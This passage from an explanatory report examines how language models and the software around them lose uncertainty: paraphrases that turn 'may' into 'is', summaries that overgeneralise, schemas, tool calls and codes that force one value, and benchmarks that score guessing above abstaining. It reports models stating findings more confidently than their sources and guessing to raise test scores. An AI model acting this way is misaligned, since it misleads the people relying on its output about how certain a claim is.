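In science, most of the change happened in the first round, while in radiology certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of sentences with raised certainty grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth rounds. The share with lowered certainty stayed roughly flat, so it did not offset the later increases.

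One series of paraphrases shows this happening in small steps. In the original sentence, there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (collections of fluid around the lungs). In a later version they "may be present", and in another they "are present". Even the small change from "could" to "may" matters, because the next paraphrase is made from the new wording without access to the original.

The X-ray sentences contained 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. They may have kept changing for longer because they had more of these expressions to lose, although the researchers did not test this directly. Changes to the scientific findings levelled off, but only after the first rewrite had altered between 37.5% and 64% of them.

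### Claims that become too broad

A summary can keep a hedge and still make a broader claim than its source. Suppose a trial reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 adults over six months. The summary "The drug may lower blood pressure" is hedged, but it leaves out the adults and the six months. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied this kind of change in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

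They called a conclusion generalised if it did at least one of three things:

- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It used the present tense for a result, which suggests that the result holds beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

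Two researchers classified the texts, and a third checked 100 of them without knowing who or what had written them. Peters and Chin-Yee report agreement of 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, far higher than the 0.25 for judgments of certainty. The two statistics are not identical, but the gap makes sense because a change in tense is much easier to spot than a change in how sure a sentence sounds.

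Overall, the odds of containing a generalised conclusion were twice as high for the models' summaries as for the original abstracts. Odds are the number of texts with such a conclusion divided by the number without one. The odds were 9 times as high as the abstracts' for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for Llama 3.3 70B. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

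An odds ratio of 39 does not mean 39 times as many summaries. The counts for 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 already contained a generalised conclusion, are easier to interpret:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table except Claude worse. Across the study, it raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have led to more of it, but they did not test this.

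In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that an abstract is a debatable standard for judging a summary. Abstracts are among the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper, whereas readers expect a summary to explain what the results mean. A paper's discussion section often goes further than the summary sentences that the study counted as errors, so some of the supposed overgeneralisation could be ordinary interpretation. Grawitch also ran the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the problem did not reliably appear. Grawitch acknowledges that this tested only one article, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2025 rates apply to newer models.

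Peters and Chin-Yee already accept part of this objection. They did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and they note that a general statement can be both useful and well supported. Their study therefore shows how often summaries omit a limit stated in the source, but not how often they mislead people about science. The omission matters for a product because someone who sees only the summary can't tell that there was a limit.

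A model can also overstate a source by adding claims to it. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested models on the kind of documents journalists work with and found that the models typically erred by adding confident interpretations that the documents did not support, and seldom invented facts. A search for deleted hedges would miss this error because the source never contained the claim.

### How human writers compare

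People overstate research too. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. They found that 40% of the relevant press releases gave more direct advice than the article, 33% made a stronger causal claim, and 36% of those about animals, cells or simulations drew stronger conclusions about humans.

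When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but it suggests that much of the exaggeration was present before any journalist began writing. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* describes a later fall in this kind of exaggeration by press offices.

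*From 'May' to 'Is'* makes a more direct comparison by running its judge on news sentences that people had written about the same scientific findings. The judge detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites. The comparison was not controlled, because the journalists may have had other information about the research and their own editorial aims, whereas each model had only a single sentence and an instruction to rewrite it. The 129 people who helped validate the judge also saw only models' rewrites, so nobody has checked how well it works on human journalism.

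A different method gives a much higher figure for people. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, used the same collection of findings and news, along with tweets. They had people rate the certainty of each text separately on a four-point scale. The rating changed in 60% of pairs, and rose in 33% of the pairs that involved news. Separate ratings on a subjective scale often differ by a point even when two texts sound equally sure, so this method probably counts more changes than a side-by-side comparison. The 60% for people is not directly comparable with the models' 44.3% to 75.3%, because the figures come from different measures.

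Peters and Chin-Yee compared people and models more closely, although they measured how broadly conclusions were stated rather than how certainly. They took summaries of the same 100 medical articles by three GPT and DeepSeek models and by the expert writers of *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models had 4.85 times the experts' odds of including a generalised conclusion, while the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure. The experts were specialists writing for other specialists, however, and a university press office might not do as well.

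### Possible causes

Removing hedges shortens a text, so a length limit makes a rewrite more likely to sound surer than the original, but it isn't the only cause. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, shorter rewrites were more likely to sound surer. Yet even when news rewrites were within one word of the original's length, several models still raised certainty in roughly 45% to 55% of them.

Random word choice doesn't explain the distortion either. When the researchers made the models always pick the most probable next token, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly through increases in certainty. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting their models' temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. The studies used different models and measured different things, so a developer can't rely on low randomness to prevent both added certainty and generalised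 conclusions.

A model might also strengthen claims it already accepts. To test this, the researchers asked the models how strongly they agreed with each scientific finding. The answers were almost uncorrelated with the changes in certainty (about −0.1).

Models may instead have learned the habits of science journalism from the text they trained on. This would fit the high rates in the news task, but it can't explain why plain paraphrases changed certainty too. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises a related possibility, that models overuse broad statements about science because they rate such statements as more credible than people do.

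Preference training is another possible cause, but neither study tested its effect on rewriting. The Tülu 3 results in the previous section give it little support, although they concern answers to questions, and a model could behave differently when it rewrites someone else's text.

### What instructions can fix

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to preserve certainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* added instructions to its science prompts to preserve the meaning, then to avoid hallucinating, then to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

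The instructions about meaning and hallucination reduced both increases and decreases in certainty, so the models still tended to sound too sure. Only the instruction about certainty nearly removed that bias. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made matters worse. The instruction about certainty may have worked better because it specified the property to preserve, but the two studies also used different models and measures, which could explain the difference instead.

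Removing the bias did not make individual rewrites reliable. If 20 of 100 summaries sound too sure and 20 sound too doubtful, the average certainty may be about right, but 40 summaries still misstate how certain the original was. A developer who tracked only the average would conclude that the instruction had solved the problem.

The researchers suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change the certainty, or training models on rewrites that preserve it, but they tested neither idea. An automatic check would also have the judge's weaknesses, including its false alarms and its difficulty with slight differences. It would need the original text, so the product would have to keep the source at least until the check is complete. A product could also send the uncertainty separately in a labelled field instead of relying on the wording, if the next component can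 accept it.

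## Database fields, tool calls and handoffs between components

A careful rewrite can keep the word "probably", but a database field that accepts only a time of day cannot store it. Much of the software around a language model exchanges data through fields like this.

### How a field forces one value

Software needs a model's output in a predictable form, so developers give the model a schema, which lists the fields the output must contain and the type of value each accepts. Tool calls work similarly. The model names a program to run, such as a web search, and supplies the values the program needs. If a required field accepts only a single time, the model has to choose one, even when it finds two times almost equally likely.

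Suppose a museum opens at either 10:00 or 11:00 on public holidays. In one case, the model gives 10:00 a 51% chance and 11:00 a 49% chance. In another, the split is 99% to 1%. If the software keeps the likelier value, both cases produce the same object in JSON, a common text format for passing data between programs:

```
{"opening_time": "10:00"}
```

If the model's percentages are calibrated, about 49 in 100 objects from the first case will be wrong, compared with one in 100 from the second, but nothing in an object shows which case it came from. Sampling the value in proportion to the probabilities would not help, because each object would look just as definite, even though the model would then write "11:00" about half the time in the first case.

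The schema causes this loss, so a different schema can avoid it. For instance, *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an output format that lets a model list up to five diagnoses with a confidence for each. A model could also leave an optional field empty, though later software may misinterpret the missing value.

### The argument about confidence laundering

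*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, a position paper from the University of Notre Dame, argues that most handoffs inside AI agents lose doubt in this way. An agent is a system in which a model works through a task in several steps, often using tools.

Components pass queries to search engines, input values to tools, and field contents to databases. The paper calls these commitments, because they record what a component chose but not the alternatives it considered.

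The next premise is that different states of doubt can lead to the same commitment. The paper writes the state before the decision as π, a set of possible outputs with a probability for each. The interface is a function Φ that turns π into a single output. Two different states can then give the same result:

π₁ ≠ π₂, but Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂)

In the paper's example, a model chooses among three search queries. It might give them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, or of 36%, 34% and 30%, but the search engine receives the first query either way. The paper calls this interface collapse and measures the loss by the entropy of the distribution π, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. For the museum, the loss is about 1 bit when the split is 51 to 49 and 0.08 bits when it is 99 to 1.

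A well-formed output looks as if it has already been checked. A complete tool call looks ready to run, and a filled JSON field looks validated, so the next component treats a doubtful result as reliable. For example, a user might ask where the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If one component passes on only that Zimmer wrote the soundtrack and was born in Germany, the next has no sign that the question was ambiguous.

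These premises need different kinds of support. The first describes a common design, though some interfaces do carry a confidence score. If it holds, the second follows mathematically, because there are far more possible sets of probabilities than possible outputs. The third concerns how components behave, which only experiments can settle. A component that was suitably cautious about every value it received would not trust them too much on average, but it still could not tell strong results from weak ones.

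### The experiments behind it

The researchers tested Qwen-1.5B, a small model chosen because it is unsure about many questions but not all. The questions came from HotpotQA, a collection in which answers often depend on facts from several sources. The model went through the same process 20 times for each question: it wrote a search query, read the web search results and gave an answer. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and labelled a question as high-uncertainty if its answers were widely spread.

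They then measured how well a later component could predict that label from what it received. In the first column of results, 0.5 is again chance:

| What the later component received | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the model's internal values | 0.874 | 89.3% |

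The paper proposes the last option and calls it latent uncertainty. A product could convert the model's internal values into a risk score, turn them into a few extra inputs for the next model, or pass some of them on directly.

The later component could not have used the question's difficulty instead. Among 600 questions, the model was highly uncertain about 78% of those that HotpotQA marks as easy, 82% of the medium ones and 77% of the hard ones.

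Those percentages also make the accuracy figures less impressive. If the test questions had the same mix, a program that always predicted "high uncertainty" would have been right about 79% of the time, which is better than the accuracy in the first two rows of the table and equal to that in the third.

The uncertainty score's poor result of 0.667 does not show that a single number is a bad way to pass on uncertainty either, because it reflects the particular score the researchers tested. They derived their labels from the entropy of the 20 answers, which is itself a single number. If a product passed on that number, the next component could reproduce the labels almost perfectly, although the product would have to answer every question 20 times to calculate it.

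The experiment also measured how much the model's answers varied, not whether they were correct, so a mistake that the model made all 20 times would count as low uncertainty. No later component had to act on what it received, so the table can't show that passing on internal values prevents errors. A separate chart in the paper shows several models becoming less overconfident when they received an uncertainty signal. This comparison comes closest to testing the last premise, but the paper does not explain how the researchers ran it.

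The results support the narrower conclusion that a small model's internal values contain information about its consistency that its answer omits. To use that information, the next component must be able to read those values, and a product that rents a closed model can't obtain them. The researchers acknowledge these constraints and still consider scores and written explanations useful for simpler risks.

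### What later processing cannot recover

A product might try to restore the lost doubt by asking a second model how reliable the result looks. Information theory limits how well this can work. Let *C* be whether a result is correct, *Y* the result that a component receives, and *Z* anything it works out from *Y* alone. Then:

I(*C*; *Z*) ≤ I(*C*; *Y*)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem. It means that processing a result without new evidence cannot add information about whether the result is correct. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* gives a simpler version: if two states produce the same output, any score calculated from that output alone must be the same for both.

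Discarding the percentages can make errors much harder to find. Suppose a database holds "10:00" for 200 museums, 100 from the 51-to-49 case and 100 from the 99-to-1 case. About 50 entries will be wrong. If staff have time to call only 100 museums and pick them at random, they will find about 25 of the errors. If the database had kept the percentages, they could call the 100 doubtful ones and find about 49.

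Some checks need no outside evidence. A program can reject an opening time of 27:00, for example, because the error is visible in the value itself. The limit also no longer applies once a component consults new evidence, *E*:

I(*C*; *Y*, *E*) = I(*C*; *Y*) + I(*C*; *E* | *Y*)

The last term is what the evidence adds to the result already received. This evidence could come from the museum's website or from facts that a second model learned in training. A second model's opinion can be useful, but it adds little if both models learned the same wrong opening hours. Even a successful check produces a new assessment rather than recovering the first model's doubt, and it requires another request, more time and a source that is still available.

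### "Probable" diagnoses in American medical codes

In medical records, official rules determine how doubt about a diagnosis is entered in a field. American hospitals and clinics report diagnoses using ICD-10-CM, a classification with about 72,000 billable codes. CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027*, which took effect on 1 October 2026, treat a "probable" diagnosis in opposite ways for inpatients and outpatients.

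If an inpatient's diagnosis is still "probable", "suspected" or "possible" at discharge, the coder must "code the condition as if it existed". For an outpatient, the coder must not code the uncertain diagnosis and reports the symptoms or test results instead. For a patient with a cough, the rules work like this:

| Doctor's conclusion | Inpatient code | Outpatient code |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
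| Probable pneumonia | Pneumonia | Cough |
| Cough, cause unknown | Cough | Cough |

Both rules cause interface collapse. Probable pneumonia gets the same code as established pneumonia in an inpatient record, and the same code as an unexplained cough in an outpatient one. The outpatient rule avoids overstating the diagnosis but drops the doctor's suspicion. Under the inpatient rule, when a doctor writes that a patient has one condition or another, the coder reports both as if they were confirmed. HIV is an exception to the inpatient rule, because coders may report only confirmed cases.

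CDC explains the inpatient rule by noting that the tests and initial treatment for a suspected condition closely match those for an established one. Murphy, in *Inpatient vs. outpatient coding differences place provider certainty under the spotlight*, adds that coding suspected conditions helps show what resources a hospital used. The code is therefore reasonable evidence of the care the hospital provided, but weaker evidence that the patient had the disease. A later program that treats the code as a confirmed diagnosis is using it for a purpose the rule was not written for.

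Which rule applies depends on who is billing as well as on the setting. According to RACmonitor's *Don't be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*, the inpatient rule covers the hospital's bill but not professional billing, such as a doctor's fees. One hospital stay could therefore produce a pneumonia code on the hospital's bill and a cough code on the doctor's.

Hospital claims have a field that records whether a condition was present on admission. Two of its codes express doubt about this timing, one for unclear documentation and one for cases where the clinician cannot tell. If "probable pneumonia" rests on symptoms that the patient already had on arrival, the coder enters "yes". The claim then lists the pneumonia as present on admission, and nothing on it shows that the diagnosis was only probable.

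Language models often break the outpatient rule by coding possible or suspected conditions. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) reports this error in tests on 120 of 207 outpatient notes that experts had coded, but does not give its frequency. In one case, a model mistook an ordinary haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c, a diabetes test, and added a diabetes code.

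The study's simplest prompt required the code field to contain only the code. A model could include or omit a suspected condition, but it could not mark one as suspected. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got the best score with this prompt, 43 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing codes. Current models may assign codes much more accurately, but the same format would still give them nowhere to record their remaining doubts.

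### The verification field in FHIR

A health record can store how certain a diagnosis is separately from the diagnosis. FHIR, HL7's widely used standard for exchanging health data, has a field for this called verificationStatus. In the current version, the field has six possible values: unconfirmed, provisional, differential, confirmed, refuted and entered-in-error. "Provisional" means a tentative diagnosis still under consideration, and "differential" means one of a set of possible diagnoses. A record of probable pneumonia could therefore give the diagnosis as pneumonia and the status as provisional.

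However, verificationStatus is optional. The same version requires clinicalStatus, which records whether a condition is active, in remission or resolved. Software can therefore produce a valid record of active pneumonia without indicating whether anyone has confirmed it. In HL7's draft of the next version, both fields are optional.

More specific guides can narrow the choices further. An HL7 guide for exchanging data about physical activity permits only the values confirmed, refuted and entered-in-error, so a system that follows it has none for a provisional diagnosis.

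Making every field compulsory would create a different problem, because software may fill a required field with a substitute. *FHIRconnect* (2025) translates between FHIR and openEHR, another health-record standard. Because openEHR requires a start time, the translation supplies one even when the FHIR record has none. Similarly, when a sender omits the date a diagnosis was first recorded, the receiving system sometimes enters the time the message arrived, according to HL7. A later reader can't distinguish these substitutes from real observations unless the record also identifies their source.

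Researchers now use language models to fill in FHIR records from clinical notes. *Infherno* (Frei, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does this using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper compares the agent's records for ten synthetic German discharge letters with records that one person prepared. The agent's version was clearly better nearly twice as often as the person's.

The researchers gave little weight to doubt in that comparison, because they classed verificationStatus as a non-essential item. An agent could omit the status of every suspected diagnosis and still do well on the essential items. They found that the agent seemed more cautious than the person about recording uncertain symptoms. This avoids false entries, but later software can't distinguish a symptom the agent left out from one the patient never had.

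The agent also calculated a start date that the person had not recorded for one condition, by subtracting six weeks from the visit date. The result is an exact date, although people rarely mean "six weeks" to the day. FHIR would also have accepted a period, which HL7 recommends for imprecise dates.

Automatic validation catches few of these problems because it checks the form of a record. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) notes that American billing codes for medical procedures must have five digits. A validator that checks for five digits will still accept a five-digit code for the wrong procedure.

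The errors in *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) illustrate the gap. Its system checked each FHIR record against the schema and tried to repair any violations. In 20 notes, 42 errors remained:

| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Missed item | 17 |
| Code with the wrong level of detail | 12 |
| Wrong relationship between items | 8 |
| Unrepaired schema violation | 3 |
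| Invented item | 2 |

Only three of the 42 errors broke the schema, as one would expect after a repair step that removes structural errors and leaves the errors it cannot detect. The exact proportions may not be reliable because the sample is small and the study used a simpler local program whenever the language model was unavailable. Still, they show why passing a schema check is poor evidence that a record is correct. They don't measure whether people or programs trust such records too much.

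### The "uncertain" label in CheXpert

When a dataset keeps an "uncertain" label, later users have to decide what to do with it. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), for example, describes a public dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. A rule-based program used the radiologists' reports to mark each of 14 findings as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned.

The program used the "uncertain" label for two kinds of doubt. It applied the label when a radiologist wrote that a pattern "may represent" fluid in the lungs. It also applied the label to "heart size is stable", which leaves unclear whether the heart was enlarged, even though the radiologist may have been sure.

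Some findings were labeled "uncertain" more often than "positive". The training data contained 4,576 positive labels for pneumonia and 15,658 uncertain ones. Counting the uncertain cases as positive would more than quadruple the number of pneumonia cases, to 20,234.

Irvin and colleagues compared five ways of using the label to train models that read X-rays. They could ignore it, treat it as negative, treat it as positive, replace it with a probability estimated by another model, or keep it as a third category. They tested the results on 200 sets of X-rays that three radiologists had labelled, again using the scale where 0.5 is chance:

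| Treatment of "uncertain" | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Consolidation (filled air spaces in the lung) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
| Negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Estimated probability | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| Third category | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

No policy was best for every finding. The best policy was statistically significantly better than the worst for atelectasis and cardiomegaly, but not for consolidation. The researchers suggest that radiologists who wrote "possible atelectasis" usually meant that it was likely. Reports also often said "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the reviewing radiologists frequently judged these cases to be atelectasis and not consolidation. A product that converts every uncertain mention to the same value would therefore tend to get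 one of the two fields wrong.

Even the reference labels omitted some of the reviewing radiologists' uncertainty. The radiologists could mark a finding as "uncertain likely" or "uncertain unlikely", but the researchers converted these to positive and negative before taking a majority vote. The test therefore gave a model credit for choosing the right label but none for recognising a borderline case.

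The released data kept the uncertain label, so other researchers could choose their own policy for handling it. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) still describes the original options. But combining datasets can remove the label. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) used CheXpert alongside data that did not separate uncertain findings, and converted CheXpert's uncertain labels to positive to match, so the combined data no longer showed which findings had been uncertain.

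### Checking the note or asking the clinician

When a field no longer records a model's uncertainty, a later component can go back to the source for new evidence. Yuan and colleagues tested this for medical codes. For each code a model had assigned, their system collected related codes from the classification, such as the code for the same injury on the other side of the body. A model then reread the clinical note and chose the best match. In one case, this corrected a code for right knee pain to the code for left knee pain.

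The benefit depended on how good the original codes were. Scores are out of 100, and the last column shows what a perfect choice among the related codes would have achieved:

| Source of the original codes | Before check | After check | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, an older specialist model | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, trained on 67 notes | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 |
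| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detailed prompt | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 |

The check helped the weaker coders but did almost nothing for the stronger ones. In a separate test where the full set of candidates always included the right code, the best method chose it only 82% of the time. A checker with that accuracy can replace correct codes as well as wrong ones, so a good coder needs an even more accurate checker. Each check also requires another model request, which may have to compare dozens of candidates, and the system must still have the note.

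If the doctor wrote only "probable pneumonia", rereading the note cannot settle whether the patient has pneumonia. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a system that addresses such gaps by having a model write a question about the clinical facts. The answer can add information that was never in the note, but someone has to take the time to give it. The model is instructed to ask only the single most important question, and to ask nothing if no answer would meaningfully improve the codes.

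## What happens to "I don't know"

A model can decline to answer instead of entering a doubtful value. It might reply, "I don't know this year's holiday hours," when asked about the museum. The next component has to recognise this reply as an abstention, but the interfaces of three leading developers have no code for abstentions. They do have codes for refusals, where a model or a safety filter declines a request because it looks harmful.

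### What refusal fields and stop codes report

A model's reply usually comes with a stop code, a short label for why the model stopped writing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven. One, `refusal`, covers requests that safety classifiers decline, but none covers a lack of knowledge. A reply of "I don't know" should therefore end with `end_turn`, the code for a response that finished naturally. Anthropic's advice for that code is "Use the response."

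Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* has codes for possible safety violations, copyright violations, forbidden terms and sensitive personal information, but again none for not knowing. OpenAI's interface has a separate refusal field, which OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes as a way to detect safety refusals. Going by these definitions, the two kinds of reply look like this to a product:

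| Interface | Safety refusal | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Text in the `refusal` field | Ordinary output |
| Anthropic | `refusal` | `end_turn` |
| Google Cloud | `SAFETY` or another blocking code | `STOP` |

Anthropic's record of a refusal can include the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology, and an explanation of the decision. This information is about the request, not about how likely an answer is to be wrong. A program that used refusals as a sign of uncertainty would therefore flag questions about malware but miss an uncertain answer about the museum's opening hours.

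A developer who was extracting data from images asked OpenAI, in a post on its forum titled *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, for a way to make the model refuse when an image had nothing to see in it. The existing refusal covered only unsafe content.

### Retries, other models and required fields

Software that checks a model's output may treat an abstention as an error. OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but not the right fields, so the company recommends checking the output with a validation library and possibly retrying. If the model writes "unknown" as the opening time and the validator accepts only times, the program rejects the reply and sends the request again.

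Retrying makes sense after a formatting mistake, but retrying after an abstention filters out the model's uncertainty. If a model abstains 70% of the time and otherwise guesses, a program that allows five independent attempts has an 83% chance of receiving a guess (1 − 0.7⁵). The program keeps the first guess that passes its check. Unless it also stores the failed attempts, the database entry looks the same as one from a first attempt.

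A product can also send the question to a second model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an automatic version of this for safety refusals, in which a developer can name up to three fallback models. The final response identifies the model that answered, and a marker records which model declined and, where available, the policy category. Only a safety classifier's decision triggers this process, so a developer who wants a second opinion after "I don't know" has to write code to detect the abstention and keep a similar record of it. Without that record, later components receive the second model's answer with no indication that the first model was uncertain.

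A required field can prevent the abstention from being written at all. In OpenAI's stricter format, Structured Outputs, developers must mark every field as required. They can still allow an empty value by listing `null` as a permitted type:

```
"opening_time": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
```

OpenAI warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, which can cause hallucinations (plausible but false output) when the input is unrelated to it. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a particular sentence then. An empty value is safer than an invented opening time, as long as later software does not read it as "closed", which is what it means in the Schema.org format.

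A web search can also replace an "I don't know" before the product receives any reply. Anthropic can run searches on its own servers, by default for up to ten rounds within one request. If the search finds this year's hours, the product gets a useful answer. If it finds only last year's, the model may answer from those instead of saying "I don't know."

### Forcing an answer to every question

Suppose a model gets 100 questions. It answers 70, of which 63 are correct, and abstains on the other 30. A developer then removes the option to abstain, and the model gets nine of those 30 right:

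| | Abstention allowed | Answers forced |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63 | 72 |
| Wrong | 7 | 28 |
| No answer | 30 | 0 |
| Share of given answers that are correct | 90% | 72% |

The model now gives nine more correct answers and 21 more wrong ones. Users get four times as many errors, and nothing distinguishes the 30 forced answers from the 70 the model would have given anyway. Someone who counts only correct answers would still call this an improvement.

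Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Give a correct answer one point, an abstention zero, and a wrong answer a loss of *c* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, only when:

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%, and a nine-point penalty raises it to 90%. If there is no penalty, the model should always guess.

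In the example, the forced answers were right 30% of the time, so forcing them raises the total score only if *c* is below about 0.43. With a loss of one point per error, the total would fall from 56 to 44. But 30% is an average, so a few of the 30 questions might be above the threshold, and a model that could identify them would do better than either column of the table.

### Why tests reward guessing

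Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests set *c* to zero, giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, abstaining never scores better than guessing, however uncertain the model is. On a leaderboard that counts correct answers, the guessing model in the example would beat the more careful one by 72 to 63.

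Researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, although its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below a flawed answer. They argue that adding more tests for hallucination won't fix this, because a model that abstains would still score worse on all the other benchmarks.

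Their solution is to add an instruction to each question in the existing tests to answer only if more than *t* confident, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. This is the same rule as above, starting from the threshold instead of the penalty. Stating the penalty means one model can adjust how cautious it is and do well at every threshold. When the penalty is hidden, a model can't adjust to it, so cautious models will do better on some tests and bold models on others.

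The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but it describes the best strategy for a test, which a model may not learn. The argument applies to real models only if developers train and select them for high scores. The results from *AbstentionBench* fit this account, since models abstained less after training that rewarded correct answers. The results don't show how much of the guessing in commercial products comes from benchmarks and how much from other causes, such as customers' preferences.

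Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. They expect that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model will invent at least 20% of birthdays when asked for them. False answers are still not inevitable in a finished assistant, because it can abstain, as OpenAI points out in *Why language models hallucinate*. The argument has since appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

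Other researchers have applied the idea outside benchmarks. *I-CALM* puts the rewards and penalties in an existing model's prompt, so a product could use it without retraining the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) changes the training instead. It notes that training with one fixed penalty teaches a model one fixed confidence threshold, which is a problem if the same model serves both a quiz app and a pharmacy. Its method trains models to follow different confidence targets, and the paper reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability.

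### Retrieved text and abstention

Giving a model documents to read does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that a test that gives credit only for correct answers still rewards guessing whenever a search doesn't settle the question.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied what models do in that situation. They call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether the text retrieved for each question in three datasets was sufficient, after the model had first agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

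All three of the large models they tested abstained less once they had retrieved text:

| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of this fall in abstentions is intended, since the documents often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient, as it was for 55.4% of the questions in one of the three datasets. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of relevant-looking text may make a model more confident. A product team could therefore add a search feature, see abstentions fall, and not notice that the model now answers some of those questions wrongly.

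These models date from 2024, but *CalibraRL* (2026) describes a similar problem in recent work on retrieval. Confidence and accuracy differed by about 32 percentage points on average, and many wrong answers had confidence above 0.8.

### How often chatbots decline to answer

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims from the news. Its August 2025 audit used ten false claims, with three prompts for each: a neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, while the share of replies repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

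The table adds NewsGuard's June 2025 figures and those from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Where NewsGuard gives only two of the three shares, the third is what remains:

| Audit | Corrected the claim | Repeated the claim | Non-response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 51% | 18% | 31% |
| June 2025 | 60% | 28.5% | 11.5% |
| July 2025 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
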